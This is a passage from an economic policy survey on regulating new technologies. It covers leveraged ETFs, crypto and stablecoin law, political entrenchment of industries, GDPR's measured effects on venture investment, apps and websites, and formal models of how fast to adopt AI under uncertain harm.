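Leveraged ETFs were a harder test for regulators. A fund that promises three times an index's daily return can lose money even when the index ends where it began. If the index falls 10 per cent one day and rises 11.1 per cent the next, it is back where it started, but the fund falls 30 per cent and rises 33.3 per cent, leaving it down 6.7 per cent. In 2020 the SEC limited most leveraged funds to twice the daily return. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, funds already above that limit could continue, and the SEC dropped a plan to make brokers check whether a customer should be buying leveraged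 funds. Commissioner Lee (2020) objected that the SEC had set its risk limits to have "no impact on funds' existing practices".

The SEC could still control new products but chose to exempt existing ones. Such exemptions avoid a fight with current investors. They also protect older funds from new competitors, which gives established firms a reason to accept a rule they would otherwise oppose.

### Crypto-assets and stablecoins

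Crypto-assets are digital tokens, such as bitcoin, that people can trade without a bank. The SEC relied on a test from a 1946 Supreme Court case rather than writing special rules for them. The test is whether buyers are investing in a common enterprise and expect to profit from other people's work. Robertson thinks the SEC had the better legal argument, but by 2023 the industry had operated in a grey area for 15 years and was worth about a trillion dollars. Its defenders could argue that strict enforcement so late was unfair, which would have been harder if the SEC had acted against the first exchanges.

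Rapid growth made the problem worse. Companies raised about $5.6 billion in 2017 by selling new tokens, while an American agency usually needs 18 to 24 months to make a rule. *Innovation Inundation*, an essay in the University of Chicago Business Law Review, argues that some firms now grow quickly on purpose, so that by the time a rule arrives they are too important to restrict. It suggests writing provisional duties such as disclosure in advance, to apply automatically once a market passes a certain size. The agency would then decide what to require before the product had many defenders.

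In 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which put stablecoin issuers under financial supervision. Stablecoins are tokens whose issuers promise to keep them at a fixed value, usually $1, so holders have the same reason to run as investors in a money market fund. According to the podcast *A Deep Dive on New U.S. Crypto Legislation*, the act also barred crypto firms from offering foreign stablecoins in the United States unless the issuer's home country had comparable rules and the issuer could obey American legal orders. In April 2026 the agency that insures bank deposits proposed detailed standards for reserves, redemption and capital, according to the fund company Teucrium's *The Last 30 Days Rewrote Crypto’s Rulebook*.

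So Congress could still put a product that had been on sale for years under bank-like supervision. It had not done this with money market funds, although the Federal Reserve made them deposit 15 per cent of any growth in their assets with it for about four months in 1980, as part of an anti-inflation programme. Stablecoin issuers probably stood to gain, because a federal law gave them a clear legal status. Agreement was harder to reach where the rules threatened income. The act stopped issuers from paying interest to holders, and a dispute over such payments held up a wider crypto bill for the first four months of 2026, according to Talos' *Regulatory Roundup 17* (2026).

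### Learning against political power

In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) describes regulation as a race. If officials learn about a technology only through its use, they need the industry to grow, but as it grows, it gains the power to stop them from acting on what they learn. This is a political version of Collingridge's dilemma. Callander uses crypto firms as a warning, saying they were the largest political donors in the 2024 American elections.

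A simple calculation shows the conflict. Let x be the share of its potential market that an industry has reached. Suppose that the regulator has learned the truth with probability x, and that the industry can block a rule with the same probability. The chance that the regulator both knows what to do and can do it is

x(1 − x),

which is highest, at 25 per cent, when the industry has reached half its potential size. If a reform halves the industry's chance of blocking a rule, the formula becomes x(1 − x/2), and the chance rises to 50 per cent when the industry is fully grown. Protecting the power to act therefore also gives the regulator more time to learn. The calculation leaves out any harm done in the meantime, which would favour acting sooner.

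In Callander's account, an industry's political power depends on how many votes it can deliver, where those voters live, how much money it has and how sympathetic the public is to it. A larger market adds to that power only if it brings some of these, which fits the money market funds' victory over the banks.

Early firms can also use this power against rivals. If a newcomer with a different technology threatens to overtake them, they can lobby for a standard that suits their own approach. Newcomers who expect this will copy the established technology instead of trying something new. Economic lock-in can have benefits, such as the lower costs that come with experience, but Callander sees none in political lock-in.

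One of the two remedies Callander suggests is for the legislature to give an agency clear authority early, before firms can shop around for a friendly regulator. The legislature can do this without knowing which rules the agency should write. An independent agency is harder for an industry to influence than a legislature. The industry may still capture it, though, so Callander thinks a new agency may be safer than an existing one.

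The history of money market funds suggests that early authority helps only if officials are willing to use it. The SEC was an independent agency with clear authority over the funds, but its own commissioners blocked the 2012 reform. Regulators had known about the danger of runs for 30 years, so ignorance was not the main problem.

Callander's other remedy is to keep market power from becoming political power. A government could let firms grow but separate the parts of the industry with the most money from those with many jobs and a popular message. Divided firms might also lobby against each other and so reveal more to the regulator. Callander does not work out what the separation would cost, and firms that profit from staying together would presumably fight it.

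The evidence for political entrenchment consists mainly of case studies. Callander offers an argument without data. Robertson's three products all come from one area of law, and Robertson finds no simple rule for when an industry becomes too entrenched to regulate. We can't know whether Congress would have acted in 1981 if the funds had been smaller, and according to Federal Reserve History, the political mood then favoured deregulation anyway. To measure entrenchment, researchers would need to compare many similar proposals made when industries were at different sizes, including proposals that succeeded with little attention.

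### Who gives the regulator its information

An established firm can also influence a regulator without political power, because officials may trust only its advice. In Callander and Li's model, discussed earlier, a newcomer seeks approval whenever it would win the new market. The incumbent seeks approval only when it would win with a real improvement, so a cautious regulator follows only the incumbent.

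Suppose each firm's version of an innovation has an even chance of beating the existing product, and the best version takes the whole market. With n firms, the chance that the best version is an improvement is 1 − ½ⁿ. The incumbent is as likely as any other firm to have the best version, so the chance of approval is (1 − ½ⁿ) ÷ n.

| Firms, including the incumbent | Chance that the innovation is an improvement | Chance of approval |
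|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 38% |
| 3 | 88% | 29% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

Competition makes the innovation better but makes a cautious regulator less likely to approve it. A less cautious regulator will approve by default once enough firms compete, refusing only if no firm asks for approval. With three firms, it would approve a product worse than the existing one about 8 per cent of the time, while the cautious regulator would miss an improvement 58 per cent of the time.

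The regulator can get more honest advice from the incumbent by offering it a temporary monopoly. Suppose the incumbent earns 10 a year now and would earn 25 a year from the innovation until a better rival entered. If it values each year's profit at 90 per cent of the previous year's, its current business is worth 100. Four protected years with the innovation are worth 86 and five are worth 102, so the incumbent will recommend approval if it gets at least five years of protection. Consumers would wait those five years for the rival's better product. Letting the incumbent buy the best newcomer would bring that product to market sooner. But in the model the newcomer has no bargaining power and sells for nothing, so the newcomer would have had little reason to develop the product.

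Callander and Li's main historical example, FM radio, fits their model only partly. Their account comes from Tim Wu's *The Master Switch* (2011), a history of the communications industries. In the model, RCA would not have needed to warn about interference, because a cautious regulator refuses approval unless the incumbent asks for it. RCA also opposed FM but profited once it spread, whereas in the model an incumbent that expects to win a new market supports it. RCA may have expected to win only if FM came late. The Federal Communications Commission may also have believed what RCA told it.

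The model makes strong assumptions about markets and advice. Firms in it cannot prove what they say, and they lobby only when they might gain. If several firms profit from the existing product, more of them have something to lose and are therefore credible, but each knows only part of what the regulator needs. With three or more firms, there is another possible outcome, in which all of them tell the truth and the regulator ignores any single firm that contradicts the rest. Callander and Li set this outcome aside because firms with nothing to gain would have to speak up for a competitor's benefit.

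Uber did not fit the model because it started without permission after officials in many cities rejected its arguments for ride-hailing. Callander and Li say regulators changed their minds once they saw the benefits. By then Uber also had passengers and drivers who would have objected to a ban, so its eventual approval does not show whether officials approved it because they had learned the service was good or because it had become too popular to stop.

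## What Europe's data protection law did to apps, websites and investment (2016–2026)

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best-measured case of a government imposing a broad rule on a fast-changing industry. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and gave firms until 25 May 2018 to comply, so economists could compare firms' behaviour before and after a known date. It replaced a 1995 directive that each member state had applied through its own laws, so personal data was already regulated.

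The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, including the code in a cookie. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser to recognise them later. A firm needs a legal basis for using such data, and for online tracking, regulators expect that basis to be consent, which people must give actively. Firms must also keep data secure, report breaches, and let people see, correct or delete their data. The law applies to firms anywhere that serve people in the EU. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of a firm's worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher.

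Much of the law's meaning was unclear. Firms must take "appropriate" security measures, considering the risk, the cost and the state of the technology, but the law does not specify which measures are enough (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*). In a 2020 survey, 21 of 30 national enforcement authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technology they needed (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022, *Privacy & market concentration*). The EU's data protection board did not clarify when a foreign website was "targeting" Europeans until November 2018, six months after the compliance deadline.

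An unclear rule can by itself delay investment. Suppose a start-up needs 10 from an investor and will be worth 16 if regulators interpret the law leniently and 6 if they interpret it strictly, and the two are equally likely. Investing now brings an average gain of 1. If the regulators' view will be clear in a year, the investor can wait and invest only if it is lenient, for an average gain of 0.5 × (16 − 10) = 3, so the start-up gets no money this year. If the regulators had announced a lenient interpretation at the start, the investor would have invested at once.

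### New ventures and new apps

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture capital deals in the EU with those in the United States and the rest of the world from January 2014 to April 2019. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, summarised the results in *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). After the law took effect, the monthly number of deals in the EU fell by 26.1 per cent relative to the United States. The fall was 34 per cent for early-stage deals and about 31 per cent for ventures that relied heavily on data. The effect was larger in the first six months than in the next six, as one would expect if some investors were waiting for the law's meaning to become clear.

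A general slump in European investment could have produced a similar gap. To account for this, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*, also compared industries that depend on data with industries that do not. If European deals fell by 30 per cent in data-dependent industries and 10 per cent in the others, while American deals did not change, this method would attribute only the difference to the law. By this stricter test, funding rounds that included American investors but no European ones fell by 19.2 per cent in data-dependent industries. American investors also led rounds less often, so European start-ups lost some of the people who evaluate ventures and organise their financing. In an earlier draft, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that American investors offset part of the decline by investing alongside European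 lead investors.

These losses matter because the EU has little venture capital of its own. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* puts it at an average of 0.2 per cent of GDP a year over a decade, compared with 0.7 per cent in the United States. Both studies end in 2019, so they cannot show how long the effect lasted. *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, presents a fall of 26 per cent as the change since the law was enacted, but the figure matches the estimate by Jia, Jin and Wagman, which covers less than one year.

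The largest estimates concern mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from 2016 to 2019. The number available reached 2.8 million at the end of 2017 and fell by almost a million over the next year. The apps that disappeared had accounted for only about 3 per cent of use, so consumers lost little when they went.

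The fall in new apps, 47 per cent after the law took effect, was potentially more serious. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by almost as much, 44 per cent. Together, the apps launched after the law also attracted 45 per cent less use, relative to the number of Android users, than earlier ones had. Janßen and colleagues inferred that success was almost impossible to predict, so the law had prevented future hits about as often as future failures. If developers could have predicted success, higher costs would have eliminated mainly the failures. They estimated that consumer surplus would be 32 per cent lower once the apps from before 2018 had gone.

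That figure is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If developers can predict an app's quality even slightly, with a correlation of 0.12 between expected and actual quality, the loss falls to 17.5 per cent. This version also fits the data on successful apps better. If people can easily replace one app with another, the loss may be about 13 per cent.

There was also no group of apps that was clearly unaffected by the law. In the year after it took effect, 42 per cent of apps by EU developers disappeared, as did 38 to 50 per cent of apps by developers in six other countries, including India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues thought the law had affected developers everywhere.

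Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps*, gave a simpler explanation, that Google was clearing old, copied and low-quality apps out of its store on a large scale for the first time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in March, two months before the deadline. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the number in its store stayed the same that spring. Janßen and colleagues had noted that the missing apps had received fewer updates and were more likely to request sensitive data. But Google was removing both outdated apps and apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, so both patterns fit either explanation.

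Google's purge explains the fall in new apps less easily, because entry also halved in Apple's store between mid-2017 and late 2018. The market may simply have been maturing. The most direct evidence of the law's effect is a 2019 survey of 650 German app developers. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. One developer blamed the "uncertain as well as non-transparent legal situation". The law almost certainly discouraged some apps, but it is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

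### Effects that faded and effects that grew

Johnson and colleagues studied the outside suppliers that websites use for services such as advertising, visitor statistics and video. They visited more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, through a French internet connection, and recorded which suppliers each site contacted. Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud-computing company to measure firms' data storage and computing. They compared about 16,000 firms that used data centres only in Europe with a similar number that used them only in the United States, adjusting for industry and earlier use.

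| Outcome | Soon after the deadline | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers per website | −15% after one week | Back to the old level by December 2018 |
| Advertising suppliers per website | −24% after one week | −6% in December 2018 |
| Concentration among all suppliers | +17% after one week | Back to the old level by December 2018 |
| Concentration among advertising suppliers | +25% after one week | +6% in December 2018 |
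| Data stored by EU firms, relative to US firms | −13% in the first year | −26% in the second year |
| Computing by EU firms, relative to US firms | −8% in the first year | −15% in the second year |

The market for suppliers became more concentrated because websites were more likely to keep the largest ones. For instance, if a site uses Google and two small advertising firms and drops one of the small firms, Google's share of its suppliers rises from a third to a half. The increase did not depend on whether a site asked its visitors for consent, so it came from the websites' own choices and not from visitors refusing small suppliers.

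Johnson and colleagues had only one set of observations from before the deadline and no comparison group, since foreign sites also serve Europeans. The number of suppliers had been growing by about 6 per cent a year. At that rate, the average site would have gone from 14.5 suppliers in May to about 15 in December without the law. The actual number was 14.9, so the recovery was nearly complete even compared with that trend. Weak enforcement may explain much of the recovery. Regulators criticised websites' tracking practices but imposed no fines for them until December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million.

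The effect on stored data lasted longer and doubled between the first year and the second. It seems to have levelled off in late 2020, although the pandemic and a new Californian privacy law make the later figures hard to interpret. The results were similar for firms that used only this cloud company and for start-ups, which seldom own servers. This suggests that firms did not simply move their data to another cloud company or to their own machines. The fall in computing suggests that firms gave up data they had been using as well as unused files.

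Demirer and colleagues estimated that the law raised the cost of data by about 22 per cent. Data accounts for less than a quarter of what firms spend on storing and processing information, so the combined cost of storage and processing rose by only 3.9 per cent. Information is a small part of most firms' costs, so total production costs rose by 0.6 per cent for software firms, 0.2 per cent for other services and 0.1 per cent for manufacturers, or about €18 billion a year in all. This estimate leaves out multinational firms, fixed costs such as a data protection officer's salary, and any products that firms never developed.

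### What people gained

Storing less data hurts firms, but it was also one of the EU's aims. *Balancing Act*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, explains that a company may record fewer visitors because it lost business or because people chose not to be tracked. Studies that count every such decline as damage therefore include some effects the law was meant to have.

Aridor, Che and Salz (2022), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, measured how many people used the new right to refuse tracking. Their data came from a firm that places advertisements on travel websites. They compared sites in five large European countries with sites in the United States, Canada and Russia from April to July 2018. The number of cookies the firm could observe in Europe fell by 12.5 per cent. Some sites did not comply, so more people might have refused if every site had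 asked properly.

The firm could track the remaining visitors more easily, and 8 per cent more of them appeared repeatedly in its data. Before the law, people who cared about privacy often deleted or blocked cookies, and the firm counted each of their visits as a new customer. Suppose five people click on an advertisement and three of them buy, but one of the buyers blocks cookies. The advertiser can trace two sales to five clicks, a rate of 40 per cent. If that buyer refuses tracking instead, the advertiser sees two sales from four clicks, or 50 per cent, and will pay more for each click. Advertisers raised their bids, and the firm's overall loss of advertising revenue was too small to distinguish from chance. The people who refused tracking gained privacy, while those who agreed became easier to predict. That helps them if firms use the data to show them better offers and harms them if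 firms use it to charge them more.

Apps also became somewhat less intrusive. The share of new apps asking for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to a user's location or contacts, fell from about half to about 44 per cent, though part of the fall continued an earlier trend. Using other researchers' estimates of what people would pay to avoid such requests, Janßen and colleagues valued the improvement at between $1 and $11 per user a year, compared with a loss of about $29 from having fewer apps. If developers are assumed to have slight foresight, the same method gives a loss of about $16. If Google's purge or a maturing market caused part of the fall in new apps, the loss due to the law is smaller still.

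Even that comparison covers only permissions, leaving out the breaches that better security prevented and the right to see and delete one's data. Nobody has estimated those benefits well, so the studies can show that the law was costly in some industries, but not whether it was worth the cost.

### Timing, clarity and design

No study compares the GDPR with the same rule adopted earlier or later, so the evidence on timing is indirect. The EU in effect deferred the rule for two years after writing it, and most firms made little use of the time. In one survey, only 10 per cent expected to comply before the deadline. Websites made about three-quarters of their cut in suppliers within days of the deadline. They had no reason to hurry, since they could drop a supplier quickly and return to it later. Investors reacted much less when the law was adopted in 2016 than when it took effect in 2018.

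Much of the information firms lacked was how the authorities interpreted the law. The authorities could have published more guidance during those two years without learning anything new about the industry.

Other costs came from the law's design and would have arisen whenever it took effect. Demirer and colleagues found that the cost of data rose less for larger firms. Johnson and colleagues found that websites with a small share of European visitors cut more suppliers than those with a large share. They suspect this is because regulators base the largest fines on worldwide revenue, so a site with few European visitors could risk a large fine for a small part of its business.

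The findings on apps bear on when to regulate. When nobody can tell which products will succeed, a rule that makes entry more expensive keeps out future successes along with failures. Success is probably hardest to predict when an industry is new, which is a reason to regulate later or to exempt small newcomers at first.

The findings on websites are a reason to regulate earlier. By 2019 Google and Facebook received 56 per cent of the world's digital advertising spending, and websites that cut suppliers tended to keep these two and drop smaller ones. If the EU had waited longer, the two companies might have been more entrenched. But an earlier rule could also have strengthened whichever firms were leading at the time.

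The EU has been slow to correct the law. The GDPR's main duties did not change in its first seven years, whereas the National Institutes of Health revised its gene-splicing guidelines five times in 40 months. In May 2025 the European Commission proposed excusing most organisations with fewer than 750 employees from keeping detailed records of how they use data. In November it proposed clarifying what counts as personal data and when firms may use it to train AI systems. Firms cannot recover what they spent on complying in 2018, so a simpler law would help new firms more than existing ones.

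## Economic models of how fast to adopt AI (2023–2026)

The GDPR regulated how firms used data but let them decide how fast to adopt new technology. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause was about the speed of adoption, which economists had few models for judging. Several models appeared over the next three years, all concerned with holding back the technology, wholly or partly. They disagree mainly about how people will discover its harms, as the two sides did in the 1984–85 dispute over quasi-option value.

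### A disaster that may never come

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Sectors that have switched would then like to switch back, but each has a probability η of being stuck. Their example is the use of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to reverse even if it proves to harm learning. The damage grows with the technology's capability, since a system that writes better can also write more convincing disinformation.

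Let p be the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ the yearly rate at which it strikes if it is. Time without a disaster lowers p at the rate λp(1 − p), whether or not anybody uses the technology, so society learns by waiting. If p starts at 20 per cent and λ is 5 per cent, which means an average wait of 20 years if a disaster is coming, p falls to 13 per cent after ten years without a disaster and 8 per cent after twenty.

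A planner should switch a sector to the new technology once this year's extra output exceeds the loss to expect from a disaster this year. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is

Q_N − Q_O > pλη × [Q_O ÷ (ρ − g_O) + (D − 1) × Q_N ÷ (ρ − g_N)].

Q_O and Q_N are the sector's output with the old and the new technology, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. D is the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of the sector's new output. The bracket is the loss to a sector that gets stuck, which gives up the old output forever and suffers damage that exceeds its new output. Dividing by ρ − g turns a yearly amount growing at rate g into its present value.

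Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) gave a numerical example in the working-paper version. The two technologies start out equally productive, but the old one grows by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent. The discount rate is 4 per cent, η is one half, and D is spread evenly from 1 to 5 across the sectors. After 30 years the new technology produces 1.197 for every 1 from the old, and p has fallen to 5.3 per cent. The chance that a disaster strikes that year and leaves a given sector stuck is about 0.13 per cent. If D is 2, being stuck would cost 50 + 86 = 136, so the expected loss is 0.18. The sector should switch because this is less than the gain of 0.197. If D is 3, the expected loss is 0.29 and the sector should wait.

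If the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent a year instead, its lead after 30 years is 0.716, more than three times as large. But damage that grows at 3.8 per cent and is discounted at 4 per cent is worth 500 times its first year's amount, compared with 71 times at 2.6 per cent growth. For a sector with a D of 2, the loss from being stuck would therefore be 50 + 858 = 908, so the expected loss is 1.2 and the sector should wait.

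The table shows the share of sectors that should have switched, according to the same formula.

| Years without a disaster | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | Under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | All | 58% |
| 60 | All | All |

Adoption speeds up because the damage a planner can risk depends on p. With the other quantities unchanged, halving p more than doubles the tolerable value of D − 1. Adoption starts earlier for the faster-growing technology, after about nine years instead of 18, because that technology soon becomes much better than the old one. After about 22 years, its adoption falls behind that of the slower-growing technology. Delay also loses relatively little of the technology's value when its growth rate g_N is close to the discount rate ρ, since most of that value then lies in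 the distant future. In the limit as g_N approaches ρ, adoption stops.

The planner in this model is not risk-averse, so the caution comes entirely from option value. The result about faster growth holds only if a disaster would make the technology do more harm than good (D above 1). In sectors where D is below 1, faster growth can be a reason to adopt sooner.

### Firms, taxes and temporary bans

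Private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a firm's own loss is the square root of the damage D, so it bears only 2 when D is 4. With growth of 2.6 per cent, 92 per cent of sectors would have switched by year 30, compared with the best share of 29 per cent.

A tax on using the new technology can correct this if it differs by sector. The right tax is the damage that the firm ignores, multiplied by the chance of suffering it:

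tax = pλη × (D − firm's own share) × Q_N ÷ (ρ − g_N).

For a sector with a D of 4, the tax in year 30 is about 23 per cent of what the sector would produce with the old technology. Without the tax, the firm would switch, because its gain of 0.197 exceeds its own expected loss of 0.18. By year 40 the tax has fallen to about 15 per cent and the sector should switch.

A government that can't tell the sectors apart might charge them all the same tax. That slows adoption but does not change the order in which firms want to adopt. A social media company may profit from disinformation that damages democracy, so its sector could be among the first to switch when it should be among the last. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider banning the technology until a fixed date in sectors where the potential damage is above some threshold, and letting the other sectors adopt it freely. They prove that a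 well-chosen ban improves on no regulation if firms in every sector bear less than the full damage. Combining the ban with a uniform tax generally works better than using either alone. They call the ban a regulatory sandbox, although it involves no supervised tests like those Britain's financial regulator runs.

The time scale depends heavily on the inputs. Acemoglu and Lensman set p at 20 per cent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and took the growth rates from a consultancy's forecast. Halving p or doubling λ would bring full adoption forward from about year 43 to year 32. The planner would allow no adoption for the first nine or 18 years, which requires a degree of control that no government has. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

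### Harm that appears only in use

Gans asked the same question with a model in which evidence of harm comes from adoption itself. In each of two periods, each unit of AI adoption brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. The planner adopts a share x in the first period, and if AI is harmful, the chance that the harm shows up by the second period is also x. Without learning, the planner should adopt AI only if p, the probability that it is harmful, is below b ÷ d.

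Suppose b is 1, d is 3 and the discount factor δ is 0.9, so that a gain in the second period counts for nine-tenths of the same gain now. If p is 0.4, full adoption loses 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2 in the first period. But it also reveals the truth. If the planner can reverse the adoption, the second period brings 1 if AI is harmless and nothing otherwise, so full adoption is worth

−0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.34.

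More generally it is worth b − pd + δ(1 − p)b, which is positive as long as p is below

(1 + δ)b ÷ (d + δb),

or 49 per cent in this example, compared with 33 per cent for a planner who learns nothing. The January 2024 draft prints the denominator as d − δb, which would put the threshold at 90 per cent. That cannot be right, because at a 60 per cent chance of harm full adoption is worth 1 − 1.8 + 0.36 = −0.44.

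If the planner can't reverse adoption, a harmful technology goes on doing damage wherever it is already in use. Adopting a share x at first, and the rest if no harm appears, is worth

x(b − pd) + δ[(b − pd) + p × x(1 − x) × (d − b)].

The last term is the value of learning. AI is harmful with probability p and the harm shows up with probability x, and the planner can then spare the remaining 1 − x a net loss of d − b. If x is 0 the planner learns nothing, and if x is 1 there is nothing left to spare. The best first step is

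½ + (b − pd) ÷ [2δp(d − b)].

If p is 0.3, this is 0.59 and the plan is worth 0.28. Adopting fully at once is worth 0.19, and waiting a period without learning anything is worth 0.09.

The next table gives the best first step at different chances of harm. Its last column covers lab learning when the laboratory detects half of all harms.

| Chance of harm | Reversible, learning by doing | Irreversible, learning by doing | Irreversible, lab learning |
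|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full adoption | Full adoption | Full adoption |
| 30% | Full adoption | 0.59 | Wait for the result |
| 35% | Full adoption | 0.46 | Wait for the result |
| 40% | Full adoption | Never adopt | Wait for the result |

When adoption is irreversible, learning by doing therefore makes optimists more cautious and some pessimists more willing to experiment. At a 30 per cent chance of harm, a planner who could not learn would adopt AI everywhere, while one who could learn would limit the first step to 0.59. At 35 per cent, a planner who could not learn would reject AI, while one who could learn would take a first step of 0.46, even though each unit loses 0.05 on average in that period. Above about 37.5 per cent, the expected loss from the experiment exceeds the value of what the planner would learn.

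In the published version of his paper (2025), Gans concludes that learning by doing "generally" favours faster adoption, and more so if adoption may be reversible. Economic Policy's summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, overstates this by describing the precautionary argument as "turned on its head" when people can learn only from use. An optimist facing irreversible adoption should still go more slowly.

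A planner at 30 per cent who can choose between laboratory tests and a partial release should prefer the tests if they would detect more than about 35 per cent of harms. The model assumes that adoption at a tenth of the full level reveals harm only a tenth of the time. If a little use reveals a lot, the best trial may be much smaller, as Fisher and Hanemann argued about wild land.

Preparing for harm can matter as much as learning about it. If better defences reduced d from 3 to 2, the best irreversible first step, given a 40 per cent chance of harm, would rise from zero to 0.78. Gans suggests investing in cybersecurity, job retraining and tools against misinformation, and creating a time-stamped archive of historical records that nobody could later fake. A country can also wait for evidence from others, but if every country waits, they will all have less evidence.

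Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer who can run a limited test before release. They find that taxes on harm do not produce the best result, because developers disagree about the risk and the regulator can't see what each one believes. A developer who thinks harm is unlikely expects to pay little tax. In their alternative, the regulator first chooses between immediate release and a supervised test. After a test, it decides whether to allow release or withdraw the algorithm.

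### Limits for a firm that knows more than its regulator

A firm usually learns about its own technology before regulators do. If it profits from continuing, regulators have little reason to trust its reports, as with the newcomers in Callander and Li's model. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, therefore look for the rule that gives the best result in the worst case, whatever the firm may learn and however fast. They assume that development is irreversible and that the firm wants to take it further than the public does.

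Suppose the firm and the public each gain 1 from every unit of development if the technology is safe and lose 1 if it is harmful. If it is harmful, the public also loses 0.1 times the square of the number of units. With a 40 per cent chance of harm, the firm expects to gain 0.2 from every unit, so it never wants to stop. The public's expected gain from l units is 0.2l − 0.04l², which is highest at 2.5 units. At 20 units, the public expects to lose 12.

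A tax of 0.3 a unit would stop this firm, but only until it received slightly better news. If its estimate of the chance of harm fell to 34 per cent, it would expect to earn 0.32 a unit, more than the tax, and would carry on indefinitely. At that estimate and 100 units, the public would expect to lose about 280, even after receiving the tax. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism, meaning that the firm is optimistic enough to continue but the public would not want it to continue. This is a natural danger when harm is rare and extreme, because each period without a disaster makes the firm a little more confident.

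Their solution is a fixed fee at the start, no further charge, and a hard limit on development. In the example, the best limit is 5 units and the fee is 1, which is what the firm would expect to earn from 5 units if it learned nothing. Once the firm has paid, the fee does not affect its decisions. The firm is more willing to continue than the public is, so if bad news makes it stop before the limit, the public would want to stop too. A charge on each unit could make the firm stop when the public would want it to continue.

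The limit also stops a firm that has strong evidence of safety, because no rule in the model can separate such a firm from a weakly optimistic one. The best limit also depends heavily on the regulator's estimate of the chance of harm. It would be 30 units instead of 5 if that estimate were 20 per cent, and about 2 if it were 45 per cent. If the regulator is also learning, the best rule keeps the fixed fee and adjusts the limit as the regulator's belief changes. This makes expertise inside the regulator valuable, since an official who learns nothing has no basis for moving the limit.

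In the 2024 model the firm learns mainly by developing the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo added learning by waiting in 2026 and found that an adaptive speed limit, which caps the scale of the technology in each period, gives the best guarantee. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose itself, given what it knows, and the firm can choose any scale up to that. In the irreversible example with a 30 per cent chance of harm, this cap would be 0.59 in the first period and would rise to full adoption in the second if no harm had appeared.

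The firm may go more slowly than the cap allows, and the proof shows that the public does not lose from this. Suppose the public gains 1 if the technology is safe and loses 2 if it is harmful, while the firm gains 1 or loses 0.5 in those cases. Leaving aside the value of waiting, the public would refuse the technology if the chance of harm were above one third, and the firm only if it were above two thirds, so whenever this firm holds back, the public would want it to.

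Of the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. Under other schemes, a regulator may promise a certain charge for further scaling and find next year that a different charge would be better. A firm that foresees this will change its behaviour to influence the new charge.

Slowing down can also give people time to develop remedies. Koh and Sanguanmoo explain that the same rule is still best if harms may become fixable over time, as long as harms at larger scales are harder to fix. They judge in hindsight that the 2023 pause letter was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. This judgment relies on later events, so it doesn't settle whether the request was reasonable given what people could have known in 2023.

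### Which line of research to back

Light-water reactors became dominant before anyone could compare them with fully developed rivals. People often cite such cases to argue for spreading research money across several kinds of AI, so that a safer one is available if the leading kind proves harmful. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) also gives a reason to concentrate the money instead.

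The model has two research paths. The technology on each path may be harmful, and people can find out only by using it. A fixed number of scientists divide their work between the paths, and a success on either path raises the quality of its technology by one step. The harm is larger than the benefit of one step but no larger than the benefit of two. Suppose a step is worth 10 and the harm is 15. If the leading technology has advanced one step and proves harmful, using it is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so people should abandon it. After a second step, using it is worth 20 − 15 = 5, so people should use it despite the harm.

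The alternative path would be worth 10 after its first step if it is harmless and −5 if it is harmful. With a 40 per cent chance of harm, it is worth 4 on average, and a regulator who had to choose one path would do better to back the technology already known to be harmful. With a 30 per cent chance of harm, the alternative is worth 5.5 on average, and the regulator would do better to back it.

This reasoning depends on the harm staying the same as the technology improves. If the harm instead grows with capability, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, and equals 1.5 times the quality, the second step raises the loss from 5 to 10. Further research on the leading path then increases the loss, and the case for developing an alternative is much stronger.

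Gans also finds that making developers liable for harm often works better than banning a technology or a line of research. Liability makes firms and scientists take account of the chance of harm, but still lets them use a technology whose benefits outweigh its harm. However, a firm can't pay for damage larger than its assets. Koh and Sanguanmoo give this as one reason for setting limits in advance, and add that a regulator may learn how harmful a technology is too late for a payment to affect the firm's choices.

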